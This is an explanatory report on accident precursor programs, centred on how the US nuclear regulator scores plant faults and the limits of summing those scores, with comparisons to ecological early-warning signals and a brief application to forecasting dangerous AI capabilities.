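# Precursor programs and early-warning signals in nuclear safety, industry, ecology and climate, and their use for dangerous AI capabilities

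## What a precursor program does and the terms it uses

A precursor program is a system for learning about a rare disaster from smaller, more frequent events that could have led to it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear power plants, runs a leading example. Since 1979 it has estimated how likely each fault that plants report was to end in a damaged reactor core. Factories, airlines and hospitals collect reports of near misses for a similar purpose. Ecologists and climate scientists search their records for statistical changes that come before an abrupt shift. Developers of AI models face a version of the same problem in anticipating abilities that could enable severe harm.

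All precursor programs deal with disasters that are too rare for past cases alone to give a precise estimate of risk. In the NRC report *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) make such an estimate from the American record. The country's main type of reactor had one core damage accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, in about 3,840 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). That is roughly 30 accidents per 100,000 reactor-years, but an estimate based on one event is very uncertain, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are about 1 and 80. They also treat all plants as identical and unchanging, although designs and sites differ and operators have changed a great deal since 1979.

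Smaller events are far more common than major accidents. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the record of a project that drew on aviation, health care, chemicals and nuclear power, gives this as one of the main reasons to study them. It also lists what a program has to do: foresee possible threats, detect precursors and sort them by importance, find their causes, and put corrections in place. But the larger number of smaller events helps only if they have some known relation to major accidents, and the three methods below differ mainly in where that relation comes from.

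### Three methods

The NRC scores events with a risk model, which lists the sequences of failures that lead to core damage and gives a probability for each step. Analysts enter what failed at the plant and calculate how likely core damage was, given those failures. A loss of grid power gets a low score if every backup was working and a higher one if a backup generator was out of service. The model links faults to core damage using engineering knowledge of how the plant works, so the score's accuracy depends on the model's.

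Many organisations have no such model, so they count near misses instead and usually assume that these are linked to accidents. Engineers in the nuclear and chemical industries have long supposed that only chance separates a near accident from an accident, an idea that the National Academy of Engineering volume traces to Heinrich in 1931. If so, a site that halves its near misses should expect about half the accidents. But if serious accidents have different causes, the number of near misses can fall while the risk of a serious accident stays the same.

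The third method needs only a series of measurements over time, not events. Some systems have a tipping point, a threshold beyond which they move to a different state, often abruptly. A shallow lake, for instance, can change from clear and full of plants to turbid and full of algae. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) reviews the theory that such systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach the threshold. The measurements then tend to vary more widely (rising variance), and each one resembles the one before it more closely (rising autocorrelation). The link between these signals and a tipping point is a mathematical result about a certain kind of threshold, and not every abrupt change involves that kind.

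### Precursors, near misses and leading indicators

The *end state* is the specific bad outcome that a program's designers choose to watch for. The NRC's precursor analysis stops at core damage. Siu and colleagues explain that other risk models continue to the release of radioactive material or to its effects on people outside the plant.

A *precursor* is an observed event or condition that forms part of a possible path to a defined accident. A standby pump that a crew finds broken during a routine test is a precursor if some path to core damage includes its failure. The National Academy of Engineering committee chose a broad definition that also covered outside events such as earthquakes, whereas the NRC reserves the word for events above a set level of severity. A high threshold can exclude dangerous events that nobody anticipated, while a low one can overwhelm staff with trivial reports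 until people stop taking the system seriously.

A *near miss* is an event that caused little or no harm but could have caused serious harm in slightly different circumstances, as when two aircraft almost collide. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) describes it as a particularly severe precursor, because only one more event was needed to cause an accident. The broken pump is not a near miss, since several other things would still have had to go wrong. Some writers use "precursor" to mean something close to a near miss. In the National Academy of Engineering's *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004), a precursor is a situation that would have led to serious harm had a few conditions been slightly different.

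A *leading indicator* is a measure that people expect to change before the outcome it is meant to predict, whether or not it is a step toward that outcome. Rising variance in a lake's algae is a symptom of lost resilience and does not itself cause the lake to shift to a different state, so reducing the variance would not necessarily make the lake safer. Repairing the pump, by contrast, closes a path to the accident. A program that confuses symptoms with steps toward the outcome may improve its indicators without reducing the risk.

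### Hit rates, false alarms and rare outcomes

Two numbers describe how well a warning performs. The *hit rate* is the share of real transitions that a warning preceded. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of cases without a transition in which a warning occurred. Someone who has just received a warning wants to know the chance that it is true, which depends on both of these rates and on the base rate, meaning how common the dangerous condition is.

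Suppose a team uses an indicator with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% to monitor 1,000 lakes, 5% of which are near a transition.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near a transition | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not near a transition | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 230 warnings are true, about 17%. In general, with base rate $b$, hit rate $h$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the share of true warnings is

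$$\frac{bh}{bh + (1-b)f}$$

The indicator is still useful, because a warning raises the chance that a lake is in trouble from 5% to 17%, and the absence of a warning lowers it to a little over 1%. Whether a 17% chance justifies a response depends on how disruptive the response would be. It easily justifies taking more water samples but may not justify closing a fishery.

Changing the threshold for a warning trades false alarms against missed events. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured this trade-off on a simulated population. They fitted one model of a stable population and one of a population heading for collapse, generated 500 records from each, and used rising variance as the warning. With a threshold strict enough to hold false alarms to 5%, the indicator caught 25% of the collapses. With one loose enough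 to catch 90%, it gave false alarms in 49% of the stable cases. At a base rate of 5%, about 21% of warnings would be true with the strict threshold and about 9% with the loose one. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Boettiger and Hastings object in particular to the conventions of significance testing, which treat a false alarm as the worse mistake even when the missed event would be a catastrophe.

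False-alarm rates are easy to overlook because people tend to study disasters after the fact. The National Academy of Engineering committee notes that near misses came before the Concorde crash, the Paddington train crash in London and the explosion at a Morton Salt chemical plant. These cases are good evidence that warnings can exist, but they don't show how many similar near misses were never followed by a disaster, and hindsight makes the ones that were look more obvious than they did at the time. Statistical work has the same problem. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated systems that had tipped purely by chance and found that common warning statistics gave an elevated rate of false positives. Anyone who tests an indicator only on systems that collapsed will therefore overrate it.

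### How a reactor gets into trouble

Nuclear precursors mostly concern removing heat. In a pressurized water reactor, one of the two designs in commercial use in the United States, pumps push water through the core, which holds the fuel, and then through the tubes of a steam generator. There the heated water boils a separate supply of water, called feedwater, and the steam drives a turbine.

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because radioactive material left in the fuel continues to decay. According to the Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, a reactor that was running at 1,000 megawatts still produces 70 megawatts immediately after shutdown. The output may fall to about 20 megawatts within an hour and 10 megawatts within a day, but the heat remains significant for weeks or months. Without cooling, the fuel eventually melts. The NRC therefore treats it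 as a basic tenet that a plant must always have a way to remove this heat.

The relief valve is one of two pieces of equipment that come up often in accounts of reactor faults. According to the NRC's *Reactor Concepts Manual*, a tank partly full of steam, called the pressurizer, controls the pressure in the cooling system. If the water heats up, it expands into the tank and compresses the steam. A spray of cooler water normally brings the pressure back down, but if that is not enough, relief valves open and let steam out. If a relief valve then sticks open, the system leaks cooling water.

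The other is the emergency diesel generator. A plant's cooling pumps normally run on electricity from the grid. When that supply fails, separate pumps deliver emergency cooling water, and on-site diesel generators can power them, as the NRC's *Pressurized Water Reactors* describes. If the generators fail too, the plant may be in a station blackout, with no alternating current from any source.

*Core damage* is overheating that destroys reactor fuel so extensively that the radioactive material released from the fuel could seriously affect public health if it left the plant. It is less severe than core melt. Siu and colleagues report that at Three Mile Island, about 40 minutes passed between when the fuel was first uncovered and when it began to melt. Core damage does not necessarily mean that the public has been exposed, because a containment building surrounds the reactor as a further barrier.

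### Event trees and fault trees

Risk models of nuclear plants usually combine two kinds of diagram. One, the *event tree*, starts from an initiating event, which is a disturbance such as a leak or a loss of grid power. At each branch a safety function either works or fails, and each path through the tree ends in a safe state or in core damage. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison 2004) describes the first event trees in the NRC's precursor program, which covered four initiating events: loss of the main feedwater, loss of off-site power, a small leak of coolant, and a break in a steam line. Analysts estimated the branch probabilities from operating records by comparing the number of failures they found with the estimated number of times the equipment had been needed.

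An example with invented numbers shows how an event tree works. A plant loses grid power. The chance that both of its diesel generators fail is 0.001. If they do, the chance that a steam-driven backup pump also fails is 0.05. If the pump fails too, the chance that the crew cannot restore power in time is 0.2. The path on which all three safeguards fail has a probability of 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 in 100,000.

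A *fault tree* works backwards from a failure to the combinations of smaller failures that would produce it, and can supply the probability for a branch. Suppose each generator fails on its own 2% of the time. If the two failures are independent, they occur together with probability 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004. Contaminated fuel in a shared tank could also disable both generators at once, say with probability 0.0006, and adding the two probabilities gives the 0.001 used above. An analyst who overlooked the shared tank would estimate less than half the true probability. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first comprehensive risk model of a nuclear plant, showed how much failures from a single shared cause contribute to risk. Observed precursors offer a check on the model, because two failures that occur together more often than it predicts are probably not independent.

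### Dangerous capabilities in AI

A *dangerous capability* is an ability of an AI model that could enable severe harm, such as carrying out major cyberattacks. Developers want to know that a model is close to such an ability before it has it, or at least before they release the model, because safeguards take time to build and a direct test, such as letting a model try to disable a power grid, may be unsafe. They therefore look for easier tasks that a model will master earlier, such as finding a flaw in a small practice program. Such a task is like a precursor if it is a step in a real attack, and like a leading indicator if success at it merely tends to come before the dangerous capability. In both cases, someone has to show that models do master the easier task first. The National Academy of Engineering committee cautioned that it may be impossible to precisely define a reportable precursor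 for new technologies, or for systems without a quantitative risk analysis. AI is a new technology and lacks such an analysis.

### Four questions for any warning method

1. What does the program observe? It could be a fault that the law obliges a plant to report, an incident that a worker chose to mention, a daily measurement, or a score on a test. Each leaves different things unseen.
2. What links the observation to the end state? A risk model, an assumption about common causes and a theorem about tipping points are very different grounds for worry.
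3. How did anyone test that link? A useful test includes cases in which no disaster followed, since otherwise the false-alarm rate is unknown.
4. What action does a warning trigger? Someone needs the authority to take it and enough time for it to work, and it has to be cheap enough to take when, as in the lake example, five warnings in six are false.

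## How the US nuclear regulator scores a plant fault

The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) program starts from *licensee event reports*, which plants must file by law after a safety function fails or degrades, or after the plant departs from the conditions of its license. Sattison calls compliance virtually absolute, because the NRC stations inspectors at every plant who would soon notice a missing report, and the penalties can be severe. Few of the reports matter for core damage. For the program's first study, analysts read about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors.

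### From report to potential precursor

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the current procedure. Reviewers at the Idaho National Laboratory, an NRC contractor, first compare each report with a list of criteria. They keep a report if it describes any of the following:

- an unplanned reactor trip (a rapid shutdown) with a complication, such as two or more control rods that failed to insert
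- a trip that involved a serious disturbance, such as a loss of grid power or a leak of reactor coolant
- the failure of safety equipment, such as emergency cooling or emergency power
- a fault to which the plant itself assigned a one-in-a-million chance of core damage or higher
- any other event that, in the reviewer's experience, could have led to core damage

About 85% of reports drop out at this stage. The last criterion is there because a list can cover only the kinds of trouble its writers thought of.

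An NRC analyst then examines each remaining report. Many need only a simple calculation with pessimistic assumptions, for instance that a degraded pump would not have worked at all. If the risk is still too low to count, the event is not a precursor. The analyst rules out other events without any calculation. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes one at the Dresden plant, where workers found air in the pipes of an emergency cooling system. An engineering study later concluded that the system would have worked anyway.

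Analysts also screen out an event if the equipment was unavailable for less time than the plant's license allows. At the Hatch plant, electronic noise shut off a high-pressure cooling system for about four hours, against a limit of 14 days. In such cases the analyst relies on the existing limit and makes no new estimate of risk. But at Calvert Cliffs, where a diesel generator was unavailable for 9 days under a 14-day limit, the analyst also calculated the added chance of core damage, which was about one in ten million.

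Sometimes the NRC has already estimated the risk for another purpose. Its Significance Determination Process rates the mistakes that inspectors find at a plant as green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing risk. ASP analysts use that color as their result where they can, so many precursors have a color but no exact score. They normally do a separate analysis if the reactor tripped, if inspectors found no mistake by the plant, or if other equipment was unavailable at the same time. The inspection rating generally covers one mistake at a time, so it would leave out the other unavailable equipment.

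### Two scores and their thresholds

The type of score depends on whether the plant had a disturbance, such as a loss of grid power. If it did, the analyst calculates the *conditional core damage probability* (CCDP), the chance of core damage given that disturbance and whatever equipment had failed at the time. If equipment was broken but no disturbance occurred, the analyst calculates ΔCDP, the added chance of core damage over the time the equipment was failed or degraded. When a reactor trips while equipment is degraded, the analyst should calculate both and use the higher one.

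| CCDP or ΔCDP | ASP category | Inspection color |
|---|---|---|
| Below $10^{-6}$ (one in a million) | Not a precursor | Green |
| $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | Precursor | White |
| $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | Precursor | Yellow |
| $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | Important precursor | Red |
| $10^{-3}$ (one in a thousand) or higher | Significant precursor | Red |

The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page describes the agency's public database of every precursor since the program began.

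The bottom threshold for disturbances is often higher than $10^{-6}$. The NRC calculates each plant's CCDP for a case where the reactor trips and permanently loses both its feedwater and its condenser, the normal means of removing heat, but all the safety equipment works. If the result is above $10^{-6}$, it becomes the plant's threshold. This is meant to exclude routine trips, in which no safety equipment fails.

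A plant that copes less well with a loss of feedwater has a higher threshold, so an event there can go uncounted even if it scores higher than a precursor at another plant. In March 2024 a transformer at the Waterford plant caught fire, the reactor tripped, and one set of safety equipment lost grid power and had to run on its diesel generator. The event scored $6 \times 10^{-6}$, below Waterford's threshold of $1.8 \times 10^{-5}$, so it was not a precursor. Four months later a loss of grid power at South Texas 1 scored $4 \times 10^{-6}$ and did count as one. Comparing the number of precursors at two plants is therefore a poor way to compare their risk.

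### Changing the risk model to match the event

For a detailed analysis, the analyst uses the NRC's Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) model of the plant, which consists of event trees and fault trees. According to Sattison, the program began with one standard set of event trees for each of the two American reactor types. Analysts later sorted the plants into classes with similar responses to a disturbance, and for events from 1994 onward they had 75 plant-specific models to cover more than 100 reactors. If a model is too specific to one plant, there is too little operating experience to evaluate an event with confidence.

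The analyst first establishes what happened and compares it with the model. The analyst then sets the failure probability to 1 for equipment that failed and keeps the usual probability for equipment that was not involved. If the model lacks something that mattered, such as an alternative supply of cooling water, the analyst adds it.

Whether a fault counts as a precursor depends heavily on which further failures the NRC imagines. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, a blog post by an American advocacy group, gives an extreme example. If the NRC combined each fault with an imagined rupture of the reactor vessel, every fault would be a precursor. The risk model avoids this by weighting each further failure by its probability.

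The first result leaves out anything the crew might do to recover from the important failures. The analyst then considers whether operators could have repaired the equipment or restored its function in some other way. Suppose a reactor trips and one part of its backup feedwater system is unavailable, but the plant also has a standby feedwater pump. The NRC gives credit for the pump only if written procedures for using it existed at the time, operators had trained on it, and they would have had enough time to start it. Plant staff must also show that using the pump would not have distracted the crew from a more useful repair. The NRC gives no credit for equipment installed after the event.

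This step can matter when a score is close to a threshold. During a test at the Grand Gulf plant in September 2024, the breaker for a high-pressure cooling pump tripped immediately. The NRC's analyst assumed that the fault had been present for a year and gave credit for operators' ability to restart the pump. The analyst estimated that the fault increased core damage frequency by $8 \times 10^{-7}$ per year, just under the threshold for a precursor. The estimate could have exceeded the threshold if the analyst had been less optimistic about how operators behave in an emergency.

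### Checking the result

A second analyst checks every evaluation, including those that find no precursor, and the branch head also reviews it. If the score is above the threshold, managers of the wider division review the evaluation too.

The NRC then sends the preliminary analysis to the plant, which has 30 days to comment. Before 2024, the NRC did this only for scores of $10^{-4}$ or higher. The plant has access to the same SPAR model and can reproduce the calculation. Commenting is optional, and if the plant does not respond, the analysis becomes final. Plant staff know their equipment better than the NRC does, but they have a reason to prefer a low score. The NRC therefore generally wants any proposed change backed by documents such as procedures, diagrams and engineering analyses.

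### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. A plant has two diesel generators, and either one can run the cooling pumps if the grid fails. Each generator fails with probability 0.05 when needed. If both fail, the crew fails to restore power in time with probability 0.1.

Suppose the plant loses grid power with both diesels in service. The CCDP is

$$0.05 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 2.5 \times 10^{-4}$$

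If one diesel was already broken, only the other one still had to fail:

$$1 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 5 \times 10^{-3}$$

The first event is an important precursor and the second is a significant precursor. The CCDP covers what could have gone wrong after the power loss, so it is the same whether or not the second diesel generator started.

Now suppose that the grid never failed, and a routine test revealed that one diesel had been broken for a quarter of a year. If the plant loses grid power 0.03 times a year on average, the chance of a loss during that quarter was $0.03 \times 0.25$, or 0.0075. The broken diesel raised the chance of core damage in such a loss from $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$ to $5 \times 10^{-3}$, so

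$$\Delta\text{CDP} = 0.03 \times 0.25 \times (5 \times 10^{-3} - 2.5 \times 10^{-4}) \approx 3.6 \times 10^{-5}$$

This is a precursor but not an important one. The score is about 140 times lower than for the same broken diesel during an actual power loss, although the plant's own condition was identical in both cases.

So far we have assumed that the two diesels fail independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of each diesel's failures have a cause that disables both at once, such as a defective part installed in both. The chance of losing both is then $0.005 + 0.045 \times 0.045$, or about 0.007. That is nearly three times the earlier 0.0025, and the CCDP with both diesels in service rises to about $7 \times 10^{-4}$.

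The effect can be larger when one diesel is known to have failed, because that failure is evidence about the other diesel. If the analyst does not know why the first one failed, the chance that the second fails is $0.007 / 0.05$, or 0.14.

| What the analyst knows about the broken diesel | Chance that the second diesel fails | CCDP if the grid fails | ΔCDP for a quarter of a year |
|---|---|---|---|
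| The fault cannot affect the second diesel | 0.05 | $5 \times 10^{-3}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| The cause is unknown | 0.14 | $1.4 \times 10^{-2}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| The second diesel has the same fault | 1 | $1 \times 10^{-1}$ | $7.4 \times 10^{-4}$ |

(The ΔCDP in the top row is slightly lower than before because the plant's normal risk, which the analyst subtracts, is now higher.) The score for one broken diesel varies by a factor of more than 20 depending on why it broke. The NRC says precursor analyses can help improve parts of its SPAR models, including their treatment of common causes.

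A real event at the Catawba plant in February 1996 followed much the same pattern. During a storm, a transformer shorted out and the plant lost grid power. The diesels started, but the breaker that should have connected one of them to its safety equipment didn't close, and operators took 2 hours and 25 minutes to close it. The NRC estimated the CCDP at $2 \times 10^{-3}$.

### Overlapping outages

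Two faults that overlap in time can be much more dangerous than the same faults months apart. The NRC calls overlapping faults *windowed events*. In one of its examples, a diesel generator failed a monthly test and was found to have been broken since the previous test. The other generator was in maintenance for five of those days.

A short overlap between two outages can add a lot to the score. Suppose the invented plant's diesels are independent again, one is broken for a quarter of a year, and the other is in maintenance for five of those days. Neither diesel could have run during those five days, so a grid failure would have led to core damage with probability 0.1. The five days contribute about $4.1 \times 10^{-5}$ to the ΔCDP and the other 86 days about $3.4 \times 10^{-5}$, which makes the total roughly double the score without the overlap.

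SPAR models already allow for some maintenance, so the analyst has to avoid counting it twice. In the NRC's example, the model gives a diesel a 1.48% chance of being in maintenance or testing at any moment. That comes to about 32 hours in three months. If the second diesel was actually out for 15 hours while the first was broken, the model's usual allowance is enough. If it was out for 7 days of a 15-day period, the analyst has to model the overlap explicitly, because the allowance for 15 days is only about 5 hours. (The NRC's document gives 2.49 hours, apparently because it multiplies by the 7 days of maintenance and not by the 15-day period. The conclusion is the same.)

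To find overlaps, analysts search the plant's other event reports, going back a year at most. If they finish an analysis before the plant reports the second fault, they do not reopen it, and they look for the overlap when they analyze the later report. Something similar happened at South Texas. The NRC had received five reports from the site, four about failures in a chilled water system and one about an emergency injection pump. Analysts completed an initial evaluation on October 24, 2024. Two days earlier, a pressurizer relief valve had been found inoperable, and the NRC treated that fault as having begun a year earlier. It then re-evaluated the earlier outages together with the valve and got a preliminary ΔCDP of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, high enough for a precursor.

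### Results for 2024 and 2025

The NRC reviewed 165 event reports for 2024. The initial screening removed 141 of them, and analysts studied the other 24. Eight of those reports produced nine precursors, because a diesel fault at Susquehanna counted once for each of the site's two reactors. The tenth precursor, a diesel failure at Waterford, came from an inspection finding and had no event report. Seven of the ten had a white rating, and two had scores of 3 and 4 in a million. Waterford's rating was still preliminary when Hunter published the results in April 2025.

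Six of the ten concerned diesel generators or, at Catawba, the ventilation of a diesel generator's room. All six faults had lasted more than 90 days. A diesel generator is on standby most of the time, so a fault can stay hidden until a test exposes it.

A year's results can also change later. The report for 2023 had counted a diesel failure at Sequoyah as two precursors, one for each reactor, based on a preliminary inspection finding. The NRC then decided that a performance deficiency by the plant had not caused the failure, so there was no final inspection rating to adopt. Analysts scored it themselves, at $1 \times 10^{-5}$ for one reactor and $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for the other, and both precursors stayed on the list. The ASP program can score such failures because it measures the danger of a fault whether or not anyone was to blame.

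The NRC identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period in the program's history. Neither the number of precursors nor their combined risk showed a statistically significant trend over the decade. Hunter takes the lack of any increase as a sign that safety programs at the plants and the NRC remain effective, but this is weak evidence, at least for the most serious events. Two losses of grid power, the only important precursors of the decade, made up about 65% of the combined risk. With so few events of that size, their true rate could double without producing a clear trend in ten years. Diesel failures are more common and give some reason for concern. They accounted for 16 precursors in the last three years, matching the program's record, set in 1990 to 1992.

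The count for 2025 is in the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026), released on June 16, 2026. Other records give a partial picture of the year. In its summary of the annual report to Congress on abnormal occurrences, the NRC (2026) found that no event at a commercial nuclear plant met the criteria in fiscal 2025. Those criteria cover significant precursors, so there were none that year. The last one was at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002. Less serious faults continued, and in September 2025 the NRC issued a white finding to the Hope Creek plant for failing to find and fix a water leak into a diesel's lubricating oil. ASP analysts usually adopt this kind of finding as a precursor. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* puts 90 of the country's 95 reactors in the top performance category for the year. The other five had one or two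 items of low safety significance to resolve.

### What the procedure misses

The highest score on the NRC's list of significant precursors is 0.4, for a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry. An engineer using a candle to check for air leaks started the fire, which disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling systems. Yet most SPAR models still do not include fires or floods that start inside the plant. The NRC added earthquakes to all the models by the end of 2017, and analysts began to count high winds in 2020.

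Analysts can still score a fire that trips a reactor. The gap mainly affects equipment that was broken when no fire occurred. A broken cooling pump is more dangerous if a fire could disable the plant's other pumps, and a model without fires leaves that danger out. To compensate, analysts consult the plant's fire studies, some of which date from the mid-1990s, and judge whether the missing risk could put the event over the threshold. The NRC does not expect an exact figure. Leaving out a hazard can only lower a ΔCDP, so when analysts misjudge, they are more likely to miss a precursor than to count an event that isn't one.

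Some events did not fit the models at all. From 1988 the program's reports listed events that were potentially significant but impractical to analyze. Sattison gives the yearly numbers:

| Year | Precursors | Impractical to analyze |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 32 | 28 |
| 1989 | 30 | 27 |
| 1990 | 28 | 53 |
| 1991 | 29 | 45 |
| 1992 | 27 | 51 |
| 1993 | 16 | 19 |
| 1994 | 10 | 12 |
| 1995 | 10 | 1 |
| 1996 | 14 | 2 |
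| 1997 | 5 | 0 |

(The 1994 figures include one shutdown precursor and one event involving the containment building, and the 1996 figures include one shutdown precursor.) In 1990 there were almost twice as many unscored events as precursors. Analysts lacked a suitable model or enough information to score these events, so the missing scores do not imply low risk. Sattison argues that when a noteworthy event does not fit the risk model, the model may be inadequate. The steep fall after 1992 partly coincides with the arrival of plant-specific models in 1994, but the program also changed its selection criteria during these years, so better models may not explain all of it. Under the current procedure, analysts who cannot readily calculate a score can still dismiss an event by showing qualitatively that the risk was minimal.

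Other faults never reach the analysts because plants do not typically report them. Safety systems usually have two or more *trains*, parallel sets of equipment that can each do the job, and plants do not typically file an event report when only one train fails. Such a failure can still score well above the threshold, as in the illustrative example, where one broken diesel out of two scored $3.6 \times 10^{-5}$. The screening criteria used in the 1970s and 1980s also tended to exclude single-train failures, and the NRC now thinks its precursor counts for those decades are probably too low.

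Inspectors fill part of this gap. ASP analysts read inspection reports and talk to the NRC's regional risk specialists, and they added the Waterford diesel failure to the 2024 list based on an inspection finding. But the NRC is cutting back on inspection. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* describes a staff proposal that, together with earlier changes, would reduce annualized inspection hours by 38%, from 2,018 to 1,245. In March 2026 the NRC (2026) approved a leaner inspection program, citing the industry's sustained performance. It plans to keep at least two resident inspectors at every operating reactor.

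According to *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), an account by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the agency's review before the decision covered precursor events, inspection findings and other data. This is somewhat circular, because a low count can mean either that plants have few faults or that inspectors find few of them. The loss would probably be limited. Eight of the ten precursors in 2024 took their rating from inspection findings, but plants had filed event reports for seven of those eight, so ASP analysts would still have received those seven and could have scored them without an inspection rating. The eighth, the Waterford failure, might not have reached the analysts.

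## How far precursor scores can be trusted as estimates of accident frequency

If a fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in core damage, a thousand such faults should produce about one accident. This suggests a way to estimate accident frequency without waiting for accidents. An analyst adds up the scores of all the precursors and divides by the number of reactor-years in which they occurred. With scores $p_i$ over $T$ reactor-years, the estimate is

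$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i p_i$$

The ASP program's first study used a version of this method, and the result started a dispute with the nuclear industry, partly because of the arithmetic.

### Why the simple sum is too high

Adding up scores counts some of the risk more than once. Take the invented plant again, with two independent diesel generators that each fail 5% of the time and a crew that fails to restore power in 10% of the cases where both are lost. Core damage then follows 1 in 4,000 losses of grid power. A million losses of grid power would on average turn out like this:

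| Outcome | Number of events | Score of each | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both diesels start | 902,500 | 0.00025 | 226 |
| One diesel fails | 95,000 | 0.005 | 475 |
| Both fail, crew restores power | 2,250 | 0.1 | 225 |
| Core damage | 250 | 1 | 250 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 1,176 |

The precursor scores add up to 1,176 accidents, almost five times the 250 that happened. The total is too high because analysts set the failure probability to 1 for a diesel generator that is broken but don't set it to 0 for one that started. That makes sense for a score meant to show how much protection was left, but not for estimating how often accidents happen.

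The overcount disappears if the analyst decides in advance where observation stops and calculation begins. Multiplying the million grid losses by 0.00025 gives 250, as does multiplying the 2,500 double diesel failures by 0.1. An NRC office proposed such a split in 1982, but Minogue (1983) pointed out in *Interim Research Information Letter 136 for the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* that it is unbiased only if analysts choose the dividing point before they look at the events.

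Faults found during tests create a second overcount. The ΔCDP of a broken diesel generator includes the chance that the grid would fail while the generator was broken. Actual grid failures are already in the sum as separate events, so adding both kinds of score counts them twice.

Statisticians have proposed several corrections. A 1998 paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, compared the simple sum with three alternatives, named after Cooke and Goossens, Bier, and Abramson, using precursors from 1990 to 1993. Such a comparison can show how much the estimates differ, but it can't show which is most accurate because nobody knows the true frequency, so the argument that the sum is too high rests on theory alone.

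Johnson and Rasmuson (1996), in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*, developed a Bayesian version, which starts from a prior estimate and adjusts it in light of the events. A simple example shows how this works, using actual accidents and invented weights. Suppose risk models suggest 3 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, and an analyst gives that figure the same weight as half an accident in 1,667 reactor-years of experience. One accident in the next 432 reactor-years raises the estimate to 1.5 accidents in 2,099 reactor-years, or about 7 per 10,000. An analyst who gave the models ten times as much weight would raise it only to 3.5 per 10,000. The estimate therefore depends on how much trust the models deserve, and analysts can't use precursor scores to judge that if the same models produced the scores.

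### The dispute over the first estimate

Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, studied 432 reactor-years of American operation from 1969 to 1979. They reviewed 529 of roughly 19,400 reports in detail and identified 169 precursors, 52 of which had scores of 1 in 1,000 or higher. They estimated $1.7$ to $4.5 \times 10^{-3}$ severe core damage events per reactor-year, or roughly one every 220 to 590 reactor-years.

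Three events accounted for about 84% of the upper figure. The Three Mile Island accident had a score of 1, the Browns Ferry fire had 0.39, and a 1978 incident in which the Rancho Seco plant lost many of its instruments had 0.25. Three Mile Island alone contributes 1/432, or $2.3 \times 10^{-3}$, which is more than the bottom of the range. The many lesser precursors therefore had little influence on the result. According to the study's preface, the estimate could be too low by a factor of 2 or 3, or too high by a factor of 10 to 100.

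The number was awkward for the NRC, which was deciding whether to license new reactors. In *Board Notification* (August 1982), Purple told the boards handling those cases that the study did not represent an NRC position. Purple added that changes the agency had required after the worst events should remove about 85% of the risk.

A month later the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, published a review that called the estimate thirty times too high. Its reviewers had several reasons:

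- The event trees left out equipment that could have prevented core damage, including some that plants installed after 1979.
- The study overstated the failure probability of backup feedwater systems by a factor of 5, and that of a system for lowering reactor pressure by a factor of 9.
- Some of the failures it counted were not relevant.
- Operators deserved more credit for their ability to improvise.
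- Three Mile Island should count as one accident in about 1,500 reactor-years of operation around the world, not in 432 American ones.

Minogue, who directed the NRC's research office, replied in October 1983 that the reviewers had added more than a thousand reactor-years without looking for precursors in them, which increased the denominator but not the count of precursors. They had also read the study as a forecast, although it estimated only past risk. Credit for equipment installed after 1979 is reasonable in a forecast but irrelevant to how dangerous plants were before then. The factor of thirty apparently came from leaving out Three Mile Island and comparing the sums of the other scores, including faults that had not coincided with any disturbance. When the NRC compared frequencies calculated in the same way, the gap shrank to a factor of 4 to 7.

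| | 1982 study | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island accident (score) | 1 | 0.27 |
| Browns Ferry fire (score) | 0.39 | 0.0036 |
| Rancho Seco incident (score) | 0.25 | 0.00036 |
| Core damage frequency from all disturbances | $4.5 \times 10^{-3}$ | $7.6 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Frequency for pressurized water reactors, from event trees alone | $6.7 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$ |

(INPO's 0.27 for Three Mile Island reflects the longer period.) The most striking disagreement is over Rancho Seco, where two groups of specialists gave the same past event scores that differed by a factor of almost 700. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, thought that large differences would probably remain even if both groups used the same detailed event trees, because the scores depend so much on judgment.

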